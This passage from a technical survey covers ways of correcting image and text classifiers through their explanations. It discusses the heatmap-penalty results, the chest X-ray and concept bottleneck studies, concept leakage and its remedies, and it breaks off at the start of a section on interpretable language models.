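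No method improved accuracy on the skin pictures, although the heatmaps changed a great deal. With the penalty on Grad-CAM, the share of the patch that Grad-CAM highlighted fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues take this as proof that the corrections are useful even where accuracy stays the same, but this overstates the evidence. The patches were part of the original photographs, so there was no clean version to show how a network that ignored them would perform. The results could mean that the network stopped using the patches, or only that its Grad-CAM maps changed.

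A control experiment with arbitrary masks was more informative. If a method works because of what the person marked, arbitrary masks should have no effect. The penalty on input gradients came close, gaining 3.3 points on the digits and 1.4 on the clothing, compared with 19.9 and 31.1 with correct masks. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so almost none of its benefit came from the feedback. The penalty on influence functions lost 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing, probably because training collapsed. HINT gained 21 points on the clothing with incomplete masks and nothing with complete ones, which is hard to explain if its gains come from the content of the feedback.

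The better methods needed little feedback. The penalty on input gradients, for example, worked with a few dozen masks. Most methods also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut during 50 passes through the training data, but CDEP and the penalty on influence functions did not.

### A harder case from 2026

Real shortcuts are often mixed up with the thing people want the model to recognise, unlike planted squares, which have nothing to do with clothing. Satriani and colleagues corrected a classifier that labelled people in photographs as male or female. They used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, to measure how well the heatmaps matched the person's outline.

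Without corrections, the Dice score was 0.316 and accuracy was 74.58%. Using five counterexamples for each selected photograph gave the highest Dice score, 0.502, but accuracy fell to 66.10%. Only two of the 22 configurations were more accurate than the uncorrected classifier. The better one, at 75.42%, got about two more photographs right out of 257. The other combined counterexamples with the penalty and reached 74.85% with a Dice score of 0.463, which is probably the best compromise. Corrections usually worked better on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently than on uncertain ones. With five counterexamples for each uncertain photograph, the Dice score fell to 0.229, lower than without corrections.

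The researchers also report that most approaches made the classifier fairer, because women's share of the errors moved closer to half. In the configuration with the best heatmaps, that share fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But this classifier misclassified more women and more men. The percentages work out to roughly 35 women and 30 men misclassified before the correction, and 45 women and 42 men after it.

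The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a background that predicted the label in training probably still helped in the test. Accuracy may therefore have dropped because the corrected classifier had lost a shortcut, and it might do better than the original on photographs from elsewhere. The experiment can't confirm this. It also used simulated feedback, as did Moazen and colleagues in 2026.

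### Corrections that fit one explainer

A penalty trains the network to change the explanation that one method gives. In a follow-up paper, Friedrich and colleagues checked corrected networks with other explanation methods. They measured what percentage of the planted square each method highlighted in the digit pictures.

| Explainer | No correction | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Both penalties |
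|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 |

Each penalty worked best on the explainer it targeted and on closely related ones. The other explainers' results also improved, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. Adding a third penalty, on influence functions, only reduced that share to 27.9%. Friedrich and colleagues therefore recommend correcting a network through several explainers at once.

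They also describe the corrected network as still relying on wrong reasons, but its accuracy suggests otherwise. With the penalty on input gradients, the network got 98.8% of the test digits right although the squares were random, the same percentage as a network that was never given a square. If the square still influenced its answers, the influence was too small to lower its accuracy. LIME may have been wrong about this network. Friedrich and colleagues also show an example of the opposite error, a digit for which Grad-CAM did not highlight the square even though the uncorrected network's test accuracy showed that it depended on the squares.

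This makes it hard to tell from heatmaps alone whether the correction worked. LIME would still mark a fault that was already gone, while input gradients would look clean even if the fault remained, because training had optimised them to look that way.

### Better diagnoses without better heatmaps

The strongest evidence against judging corrections by their heatmaps comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the common assumption that a network that generalises well relies on the parts of an image a doctor would examine. They trained networks with several kinds of correction, ten times each, and checked whether accuracy and heatmaps improved together.

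Correcting explanations made models rely on the right features in artificial pictures. The task was to tell one cross from two, and a square's position in the left or right corner indicated the correct answer in training but the wrong answer in the test. An uncorrected network had a test AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross pictures in the wrong order. The penalties prevented this, and the heatmaps moved from the square to the crosses.

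The X-ray tasks had more realistic shortcuts. In the enlarged-heart task, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of the two imaging centres, and the test data reversed this pattern. Uncorrected networks tended to use the patients' shoulders, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the pneumonia task, the shortcut was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Experts had drawn boxes around the diseased regions.

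Viviano and colleagues tried five ways of using the masks:

- Masked training shows the network only pictures in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- ActDiff shows it whole pictures but penalises any difference between its internal activity on the whole picture and on the shuffled version.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two kinds of activity apart, and trains the first to prevent it.
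- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
- The last method is Ross and colleagues' right-reasons penalty.

The overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. Integrated gradients determine which pixels are most important.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
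|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right-reasons penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| No correction, no shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest average AUROC, slightly ahead of the adversarial method, but its heatmaps overlapped less with the doctors' boxes than the uncorrected network's did. GradMask had the best overlap, or tied for it, under input gradients and two other attribution methods, but its AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved on the uncorrected network in both AUROC and overlap, while masked training gave the best diagnoses with overlap close to the uncorrected network's.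 Across all the runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between accuracy and overlap.

The corrections often helped. Four of the five methods improved the pneumonia AUROC considerably, although none recovered all of the performance lost to the shortcut. But the heatmap was a poor sign of whether a correction had worked. Corrections could also do harm when the training data didn't contain the shortcut. In that case, ActDiff reduced the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

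The right-reasons penalty may have performed poorly because of how it was formulated and tuned. Both tasks have two classes, and with two classes this penalty vanishes whenever the network is undecided, whereas GradMask's does not. Viviano and colleagues also searched for the penalty's weight only between 0.0001 and 10, although Ross and colleagues had used 1,000 in most of their experiments. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a well-tuned penalty than about the version tested.

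The researchers tuned the other methods on data in which the shortcut was already reversed, an advantage developers rarely have. Viviano and colleagues warn that their samples were small, their shifts between training and test data were large, and all their real data was medical. They don't claim that accuracy and heatmaps are unrelated everywhere. But a better heatmap was poor evidence of a better model in medical imaging, which is one of the main uses proposed for such corrections.

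### How an explanation can improve while the reliance remains

Training adjusts the parameters in whatever way lowers the loss, and changing the model's explanation is sometimes easier than removing its reliance on a shortcut.

The network can respond to the shortcut in steps. Suppose that $t$ is 0 when the source tag is absent and 1 when it is present, and that the tag adds

$$g(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

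to the score for "horse". The derivative is $6t(1 - t)$, which is 0 at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. Every photograph has one of these two values, so the penalty on input gradients is 0 and the gradient heatmap shows nothing on the tag. Yet removing the tag lowers the score by $g(1) - g(0) = 1$. Integrated gradients, with a baseline that has no tag, would give the tag the full score of 1. Real networks are rarely so neat, but Heo and colleagues' curved class boundary was a milder case of the same thing.

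Grad-CAM can miss a shortcut for a different reason. Each cell in a network's last convolutional layer summarises a large area of the picture, so information about the tag in the corner can reach the cells over the horse. Penalising the corner cells doesn't stop the model from using the tag through the cells over the horse. If it does, the heatmap highlights the horse.

The shortcut may also be present in places nobody marked. X-rays from two hospitals can differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole picture, including the lungs, so a mask around the lungs excludes only some of the evidence of where the picture was taken. Viviano and colleagues think this could explain their results, since a network can build detectors from features inside the mask that also respond to features outside it. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location in the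 image, in which case no mask could describe it.

A test that changes the shortcut detects all of these failures, because it doesn't depend on the explanation. It can be as simple as pasting a tag, swapping a background or collecting pictures from a third hospital.

### Do human highlights help text models?

Text seems a better case for corrections, because people can point to a word more precisely than to a region of an X-ray. Hartmann and Sonntag list 29 works that trained text models on human explanations, and nearly all reported some improvement over training without them. Some models learned more from the same number of examples, while others did better on texts from a new source or showed less bias. Explanations are slow to write, but Wang and colleagues (2020), whom the survey cites, found a gain even when annotation took the same total time with explanations as without.

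This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers tend to publish methods that work, and Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared the methods with one another. One exception is Pruthi and colleagues (2022), who found that penalising wrong attributions worked slightly better than training a model to predict the highlights as a second task, and needed fewer examples. Another is Stacey and colleagues (2022), who got similar results from highlights and written explanations, but the people who wrote those explanations had been encouraged to reuse the highlighted words.

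It is also unclear what makes a highlight useful. Two plausible criteria are sufficiency, meaning that the label follows from the highlighted words alone, and comprehensiveness, meaning that nothing important remains without them. According to the survey, Carton and colleagues found in 2020 that human highlights often don't meet these criteria, and that models can still improve by training on insufficient ones. A year later, they found that models benefit from highlights that lead to accurate predictions when the model sees nothing else. Testing either criterion relies on a model's predictions, so the results can't separate the information in a highlight from that model's ability to use it.

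*When Can Models Learn From Explanations* (2021) describes a cleaner test, using an artificial task in which the right reason for each label is known exactly. Each input is a sequence of integers, and one of two comparisons decides its label, such as whether one number occurs more often than another. An indicator determines which one. The other comparison is the shortcut, and the researchers varied how often it agreed with the label. They gave the model explanations that named only the numbers in the deciding comparison. This should have been ideal feedback, but it didn't help the model, whether or not the two comparisons were correlated.

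Hartmann and Sonntag draw from this work the general condition that an explanation helps if the model can infer the relevant hidden information more easily from the input and explanation together than from the input alone. Even a correct highlight can fail this condition. For example, highlighting "blond" and "brown hair" would fail it for a model that doesn't know the two colours exclude each other.

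### What happens when real people give the feedback

Most experiments so far have used a program instead of a person to correct the explanations. Studies with real people have mostly measured how explanations and corrections affect trust, rather than whether corrections make models rely on the right things.

Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated model learning a rule for pictures of nine black or white squares. A picture was positive if both top corners were white. Across 30 pictures, the model's accuracy rose in three stages from 50% to 100%. One group saw only the model's answers and the correct ones. A second group also saw red dots on the two squares that supposedly mattered most, and the dots settled on the top corners. A third group saw the same answers, but the dots settled on the wrong squares.

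People who saw no explanations trusted the model once it was accurate. Correct explanations could raise trust earlier, while the model still made many mistakes. Wrong explanations lowered trust even when every answer was right. People evidently care whether a model's reasons are right, even when its answers are. But the participants only watched the model, so the study doesn't show how correcting a model affects people's trust in it.

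The email sorter EluciDebug let its users make corrections. Pesenti and colleagues cite the 2015 study of it by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that people without technical training can quickly adapt an email filter through its explanations, and often want to. But Teso and colleagues point out that EluciDebug's designers built it for interpretable classifiers. The heatmap that a user corrects may not accurately describe the network behind it, so EluciDebug's success is weak evidence that corrections work on opaque models.

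Correcting a system may also help people understand it. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019), people who could adjust a system's reasoning scored higher on a measure of understanding and satisfaction than people who could not. Understanding did not improve significantly with repeated use among people who gave no feedback on the explanations.

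Satisfaction, however, is a poor measure of whether explanations help. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim US Social Security benefits. During practice, one group received explanations based on how the correct answer is calculated, another received empty explanations with no new information, and a third received none. The people given useful explanations later made smaller errors than those given empty ones and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups, yet people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. Nobody corrected a model in this study, but its results give reason to doubt studies of corrections that rely on asking people whether they liked the explanations.

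Two earlier studies, which Pesenti and colleagues summarise, suggested that feedback might have harmful side effects. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw the model give correct answers early relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while people who saw its errors early underestimated it. If the order of examples also distorted people's corrections, the training software could make their feedback less reliable through its choice of which example to show next.

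Pesenti and colleagues tested this with their boxes around blurred faces. In the first of their two studies, 359 people saw the same 40 photographs, but some saw most of the misplaced boxes early and others saw most of them late. The final boxes covered about 76% of the face's true position on average, with almost no difference between the groups. The order had a small effect on hard photographs. When the model's box was wrong, the final boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the model's box by 19%, compared with 24% for the other groups.

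In the second study, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The quality of the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the model in the second. Perhaps people judge a model afresh when they are told it has changed. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups in either study.

These two studies test the order of examples under better conditions than the earlier studies did, because participants inspected and corrected explanations, and the researchers recorded what participants did as well as what they said. But everyone in both studies gave feedback. Without a group that only watched, the studies can't confirm or refute the finding that giving feedback lowers trust. Lower trust also isn't always a bad outcome, since someone who has just corrected 16 misplaced boxes out of 40 has good reason to doubt the model.

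### When the person is wrong

All these methods teach a model what a person believes about the task. In the worked example with a genuine feature and a shortcut, marking the shortcut as irrelevant gave a score of 0.763 after the shortcut reversed. If the person mistakenly marks the genuine feature as irrelevant, the two weights swap, and the model relies almost entirely on the shortcut. After the reversal, its score is −0.763, so its answer is wrong, but its explanation matches the person's expectations as well as before.

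Such mistakes are not rare under time pressure. In the first study by Pesenti and colleagues, people had to decide quickly, and some moved correct boxes off the face. When the model's box was already in the right place, people's final boxes overlapped it by 92% on easy photographs but only 67% on hard ones. Training on these corrections would have introduced errors into explanations that had none. An expert with more time should do better, but experts also face the hardest cases, where even they can't be sure of the right reason.

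The usual measures of success don't detect mistakes in the mask. The Dice score, the overlap with a doctor's box and the share of a marked square that a heatmap highlights all measure agreement with the mask, so a model can score very well even when the mask is wrong. Detecting the mistake requires an outcome that doesn't depend on the person who drew the mask, such as a later diagnosis or accuracy at another hospital.

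Feedback is safer when it rules out only what a person is sure is irrelevant. The plant physiologist excluded the agar but left the network free to use anything on the leaf, so the corrected network could still recognise infected leaves that had no visible symptoms. If she had marked the visible spots as the only valid evidence, the penalty would have discouraged the network from using a signal she couldn't see.

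## How do concept bottlenecks make the explanation part of the prediction?

A concept bottleneck network first estimates a set of properties that people have named, such as "has a mane", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The estimates serve as the explanation and also determine the answer, unlike a heatmap, which plays no part in computing the answer it explains.

The idea is older than deep learning's success with images, but early versions were less accurate than ordinary networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a simple method that works for almost any network. The method resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match its concept. The first stage $g$ turns an input $x$ into concept values $g(x)$, and the second stage $f$ turns those values into a label. Each training example $i$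 needs a correct label $y_i$ and a true value $c_{ij}$ for every concept $j$.

There are two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the estimated concept values are from the true ones, and the label loss $L_Y$ measures how wrong the final answer is. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In separate training, the first stage learns to estimate the concepts, and the second learns to predict labels from the true concept values, so it never sees an estimate until the network is in use. In sequential training, the second stage learns from the finished first stage's estimates and can adapt to its errors. Joint training adjusts both stages at once:

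$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely each unit must match the concept it is named after. At $\lambda = 0$, nothing ties the units to those concepts, and the network is an ordinary one. With a small $\lambda$, training can move the units slightly away from their concepts where that improves the label predictions.

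### Correcting one prediction

Suppose a bottleneck has two concepts, a mane ($c_1$) and hooves ($c_2$), and the second stage computes

$$\text{score} = 2c_1 + c_2 - 1.5$$

and answers "horse" if the score is positive. For a horse with a tightly braided mane, the first stage estimates $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 0.8$. The score is −0.3, so the answer is no. A person who can see the mane sets $c_1$ to 1. The score becomes 1.3 and the answer becomes yes.

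Researchers call changing the network's estimate of a concept an intervention. A radiologist could use one to fix a mistake, or to find out whether the network would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. An intervention does not show what causes arthritis. Correcting the estimate for swelling can improve the prediction even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

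The intervention also leaves the network unchanged, so the next braided mane will probably get the same low value and somebody will have to correct it again. In explanatory interactive learning, a correction changes the parameters and so affects how the network handles later pictures. Developers can combine the two approaches. Teso and colleagues list several methods that collect people's corrections to concept attributions and train on them, usually by adding a term to the loss.

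### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network had to grade from 0 to 3 for arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Radiologists had rated ten concepts for each X-ray, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The bird dataset had 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black. The knee figures are root mean square errors, in grades.

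| Training | Knees: error | Birds: wrong species | Birds on shuffled backgrounds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Stages trained in sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Stages trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and a sequentially trained bottleneck network did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. On the bird task, all three versions of the bottleneck network were less accurate than the ordinary network.

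The last column shows results from a test of how much the networks relied on the background. The researchers cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of scenery in training, and then shuffled the scenery for the test. The bottleneck networks relied on the background less, because a concept such as black wings is shared by many species and so appeared against many backgrounds in training. But they still got nearly half the birds wrong, and their concept errors were about twice as common as on the original photographs, so some of the concept detectors had probably learned to use the scenery too.

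To test interventions, the researchers replaced estimated concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Separate training gave the best results once all ten were correct, as expected, since its second stage had learned from true values. For a jointly trained network with a very small $\lambda$, corrections made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

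The bird interventions make the method look better than it is. Because the recorded attributes were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the values that most birds of that species had. A "corrected" value therefore describes the species, which reveals part of the answer. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting every concept reduced the bird error to 0%. Some of these corrections contradicted the photograph. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, so the network had to receive the value "black" even for the few with white underparts to name them correctly.

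On pictures of skin disease, the error stayed around 29% even after every concept was corrected, perhaps because the concepts leave out something the diagnosis needs. In Shin and colleagues' simulated data, the error after full correction was about 13% when half the concepts were hidden and zero when none were.

Interventions can also make predictions worse. Many researchers set a concept to zero when the relevant part of the bird is not visible, even though a hidden wing, for example, may well be black. When Shin and colleagues did this for photographs on which the network had estimated every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

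### Choosing what to ask

No expert will check 112 concepts for every photograph, so the software has to choose which ones to ask about. One rule is to ask about the concept whose value is closest to 0.5, the most uncertain one. In the horse example this rule gives a tie, because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5. Another is to ask about the concept whose true value is likely to change the prediction most. If the estimates are treated as probabilities, there is a 20% chance that $c_1$ is really 1, which would raise the score by 1.6, and an 80% chance that it is 0, which would lower it by 0.4. The expected change is $0.2 \times 1.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. For $c_2$ it is 0.32, and neither possible value of $c_2$ would make the score positive, so the software should ask about $c_1$, the mane.

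Shin and colleagues compared such rules on the bird pictures. Halving the error took 43 corrections when the software chose concepts at random, and 12 when it chose the most uncertain ones. On the skin pictures, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller. That rule needs about two extra runs of the second stage per concept, which take little time compared with an expert's correction.

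Questions also differ in how much expertise they take to answer. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that a non-expert can recognise a fracture or a medical device on a chest X-ray, but it takes a nurse or physician to recognise an enlarged heart and a radiologist to recognise some other findings. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) ranks the concepts separately for each example and considers them in combination, since one concept may matter only when another is present.

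In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) consider networks that handle routine cases alone and get human help only on uncertain ones. They measure the work saved as the share of cases the network decides, minus the average share of concepts that a person has to check. In one test, the network decides whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A single wrong concept can make it reject a valid board. If each concept were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the network would reject $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or about 24%, of the valid boards. A network can therefore detect each concept accurately and still give poor answers, and having a person check a few well-chosen concepts can help a lot.

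### Newer results, and the first with people

Recent bottlenecks are more accurate, and simulated corrections still help them. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the values of the concepts recorded as present in each picture increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. On the birds, the edits also made about 10% of the previously correct predictions wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier predicts the class from it. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong, which shows that the classifier responds to the caption. However, the researchers took that concept from the top of the list for the correct class, so a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't choose it this way.

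Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, report what they describe as the first studies of people working on a task with a concept bottleneck model. In the first study, twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin conditions from ten pictures, with a network as a second opinion. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a network that suggested moves.

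People intervened less often than in the simulations. Seven of the 12 dermatology participants intervened, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could. Of the 93 interventions on skin pictures, 14 changed the network's diagnosis. In nearly half of the 93, people chose an in-between value or changed the same concept more than once, which suggests that they were testing the network or were unsure of the right value. Participants with concept explanations agreed with the network more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. Twelve experts are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the large gains in simulations depend on a person who checks every concept and never makes a mistake, and no one in either study did that.

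### Concept leakage

The second stage receives a number for each concept, and that number can carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called concept leakage. Suppose the first stage gives a mane the value 0.9 in photographs with a source tag and 0.8 in photographs without one. Both values correctly indicate a mane, but the second stage can use the difference to detect the tag.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that uses a local biopsy to predict concepts such as tumour grade, then recommends cancer treatment from those concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The network may therefore learn to encode clues about the spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase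 or alter those clues, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed leakage by training knee networks with only one concept. If the network's value for that concept carried no other information, the network should do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. Across the ten concepts, that predictor had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. Most of the information they used evidently had nothing to do with the labeled concept. Networks whose stages were trained separately had errors close to the predictor's.

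Concept values can carry extra information even when the two stages are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value for both was always 0. They then froze this stage and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using the two values. With correct values, the second stage would have been right half the time, but its accuracy was 69%. The first stage's estimates varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which gave the second stage some information about the digit's shape.

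Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with ten times as much weight on the concept loss. Both identified every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the estimated concept values with the true ones, the first network's accuracy stayed perfect and the second's fell by 67 percentage points. To measure leakage directly, they propose a score for each concept:

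$$\text{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_j;\, y) - I(c_j;\, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information one variable contains about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. The score is above zero if the estimate $\hat{c}_j$ contains more information about the label than the true concept $c_j$ does. Networks with higher scores, averaged over concepts, tended to lose more accuracy under correction, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 on eight datasets.

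A concept detector may also rely on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues' heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Heatmaps are weak evidence, but these have a plausible explanation. When every bird of a species has the same recorded leg colour, a detector that recognises the species can get the colour right without using the leg.

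### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the second stage receives it, so that 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts revealed nothing about the labels. The network was highly accurate with unrounded values, which only leakage could explain, and its accuracy fell to about chance when the values were rounded.

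Rounding also discards information about how uncertain the network is, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The same paper recovers some of it by rounding the values in each of several randomly varied runs of the network and averaging the results. Rounding can still reduce accuracy substantially. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that networks with rounded values started far behind its own networks and improved slowly when a person corrected only a few concepts. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry more information about the input than one might expect.

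Another remedy is to add a channel for information that the named concepts don't cover, in the hope that those concepts will then carry only their own information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on artificial data with three independent concepts, one of them unnamed. The extra channel did not reliably learn the unnamed concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the named ones. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out another drawback, which is that a person can't cleanly correct a concept if the extra channel also carries information about it.

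Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that such a channel can work if training includes corrections. The method adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the first stage's output after all the named concepts have their true values. The second stage has to answer well from corrected concepts, so it learns to use them, and the unnamed values only need to supply what is missing. On the birds with just 22 named concepts, a network with 500 unnamed values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for one with separately trained stages and no extra channel. It estimated the named concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. For each species, the five most heavily weighted inputs were nearly the same in both networks.

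These results show that leakage doesn't always ruin interventions, but the explanation is still incomplete, because most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from the 500 values that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a network without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate. But Parisini and colleagues conclude that, for high-risk uses, a task isn't suited to this approach if the available concepts can't predict the label well. A partial explanation does little harm when the task is naming birds, but in the biopsy example the unnamed part might be whether the cancer has spread, which is the fact a doctor would most want to check.

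Concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, raise the same issue. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the accuracy of such a network essentially unchanged, so its predictions can't have depended mostly on the named concepts.

A third approach penalises information that the concepts shouldn't carry. Concept whitening, for example, makes the concept values uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with its own square is zero, although it determines the square. Mahinpei and colleagues whitened a network that judged whether a digit was less than 4. They matched one part of its internal representation to "is a 1" and another to "is a 2", and left other parts free to capture the missing concept, "is a 3".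 They could still predict each of the three concepts from any of these parts. They suggest penalising mutual information instead, provided that the concepts are independent. Many concepts aren't, such as bone spurs and narrow joints, which tend to occur together in worn knees. A penalty that made their values independent would distort both.

The usual concept loss makes each value contain its concept but doesn't keep other information out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* therefore penalise all information beyond the concept itself. This penalty is hard to calculate because mutual information is hard to estimate when a representation has many dimensions. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy rose steadily as each group of concepts was corrected.

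### The price of concept labels

Someone has to supply the true concept values. The full bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. Few such datasets exist, so researchers often reuse the same ones. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird dataset. They criticize it because its labels are noisy, missing or subjective, and because correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical purpose. Koh and colleagues point out that concept labels can be worth collecting where examples are scarce. The knee network needed only a quarter of the X-rays, and a doctor who is already reading a scan can note a few findings with little extra effort.

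Developers can instead generate the concepts automatically. A language model proposes properties that might distinguish the classes, and a model trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, scores each picture for each property. Developers can also add such a bottleneck to a network that has already been trained. Guide Labs used its own automatic pipeline to label text with over 33,000 concepts for its language model, as Madsen and colleagues describe.

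Automatic labels bring back several of the earlier problems. People have to check a sample to estimate how many are wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these networks still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, and that the method requires concepts that people can put into words and the scoring model understands, which rules out some specialised fields. Parisini and colleagues also expect leakage, because the scores are unrounded numbers that can carry other information about the picture.

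Having many concepts also makes corrections difficult. *Chat-CBM* (2025) calls direct corrections nearly infeasible in networks with hundreds or thousands of generated concepts, because users can't find the ones worth changing. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. In *Chat-CBM*'s experiments, a second language model chooses the edits, but that model also receives the correct label, which a user wouldn't have.

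## Can a large language model be trained to be interpretable, and at what cost in capability?

A concept bottleneck model that classifies bird photographs needs only 112 concepts because it only has to tell species apart. A language model has to predict words in text about almost anything, and no list of concepts covers all of that. Its designers can let it also use information that no listed concept describes, or they can drop named concepts and make the model's computation easier to follow.

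Gao and colleagues sort existing designs into five families. Functional transparency builds the model from pieces with a simple mathematical meaning, such as a sum of curves, one for each input feature. Concept alignment ties internal values to named concepts, as in a concept bottleneck. Representational decomposability splits a representation into parts that people can change separately. Backpack language models, for example, store several fixed "sense" vectors for each word and predict from a weighted sum of them. Explicit modularisation divides the network into small experts, with a router that selects which ones process each input. Latent sparsity induction keeps the ordinary architecture but trains it to use few connections or few active units. Every family has a tradeoff. A Backpack model may perform poorly when the senses of two words interact in a way that a sum can't express, and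 a router may send most inputs to a few overloaded experts. Researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

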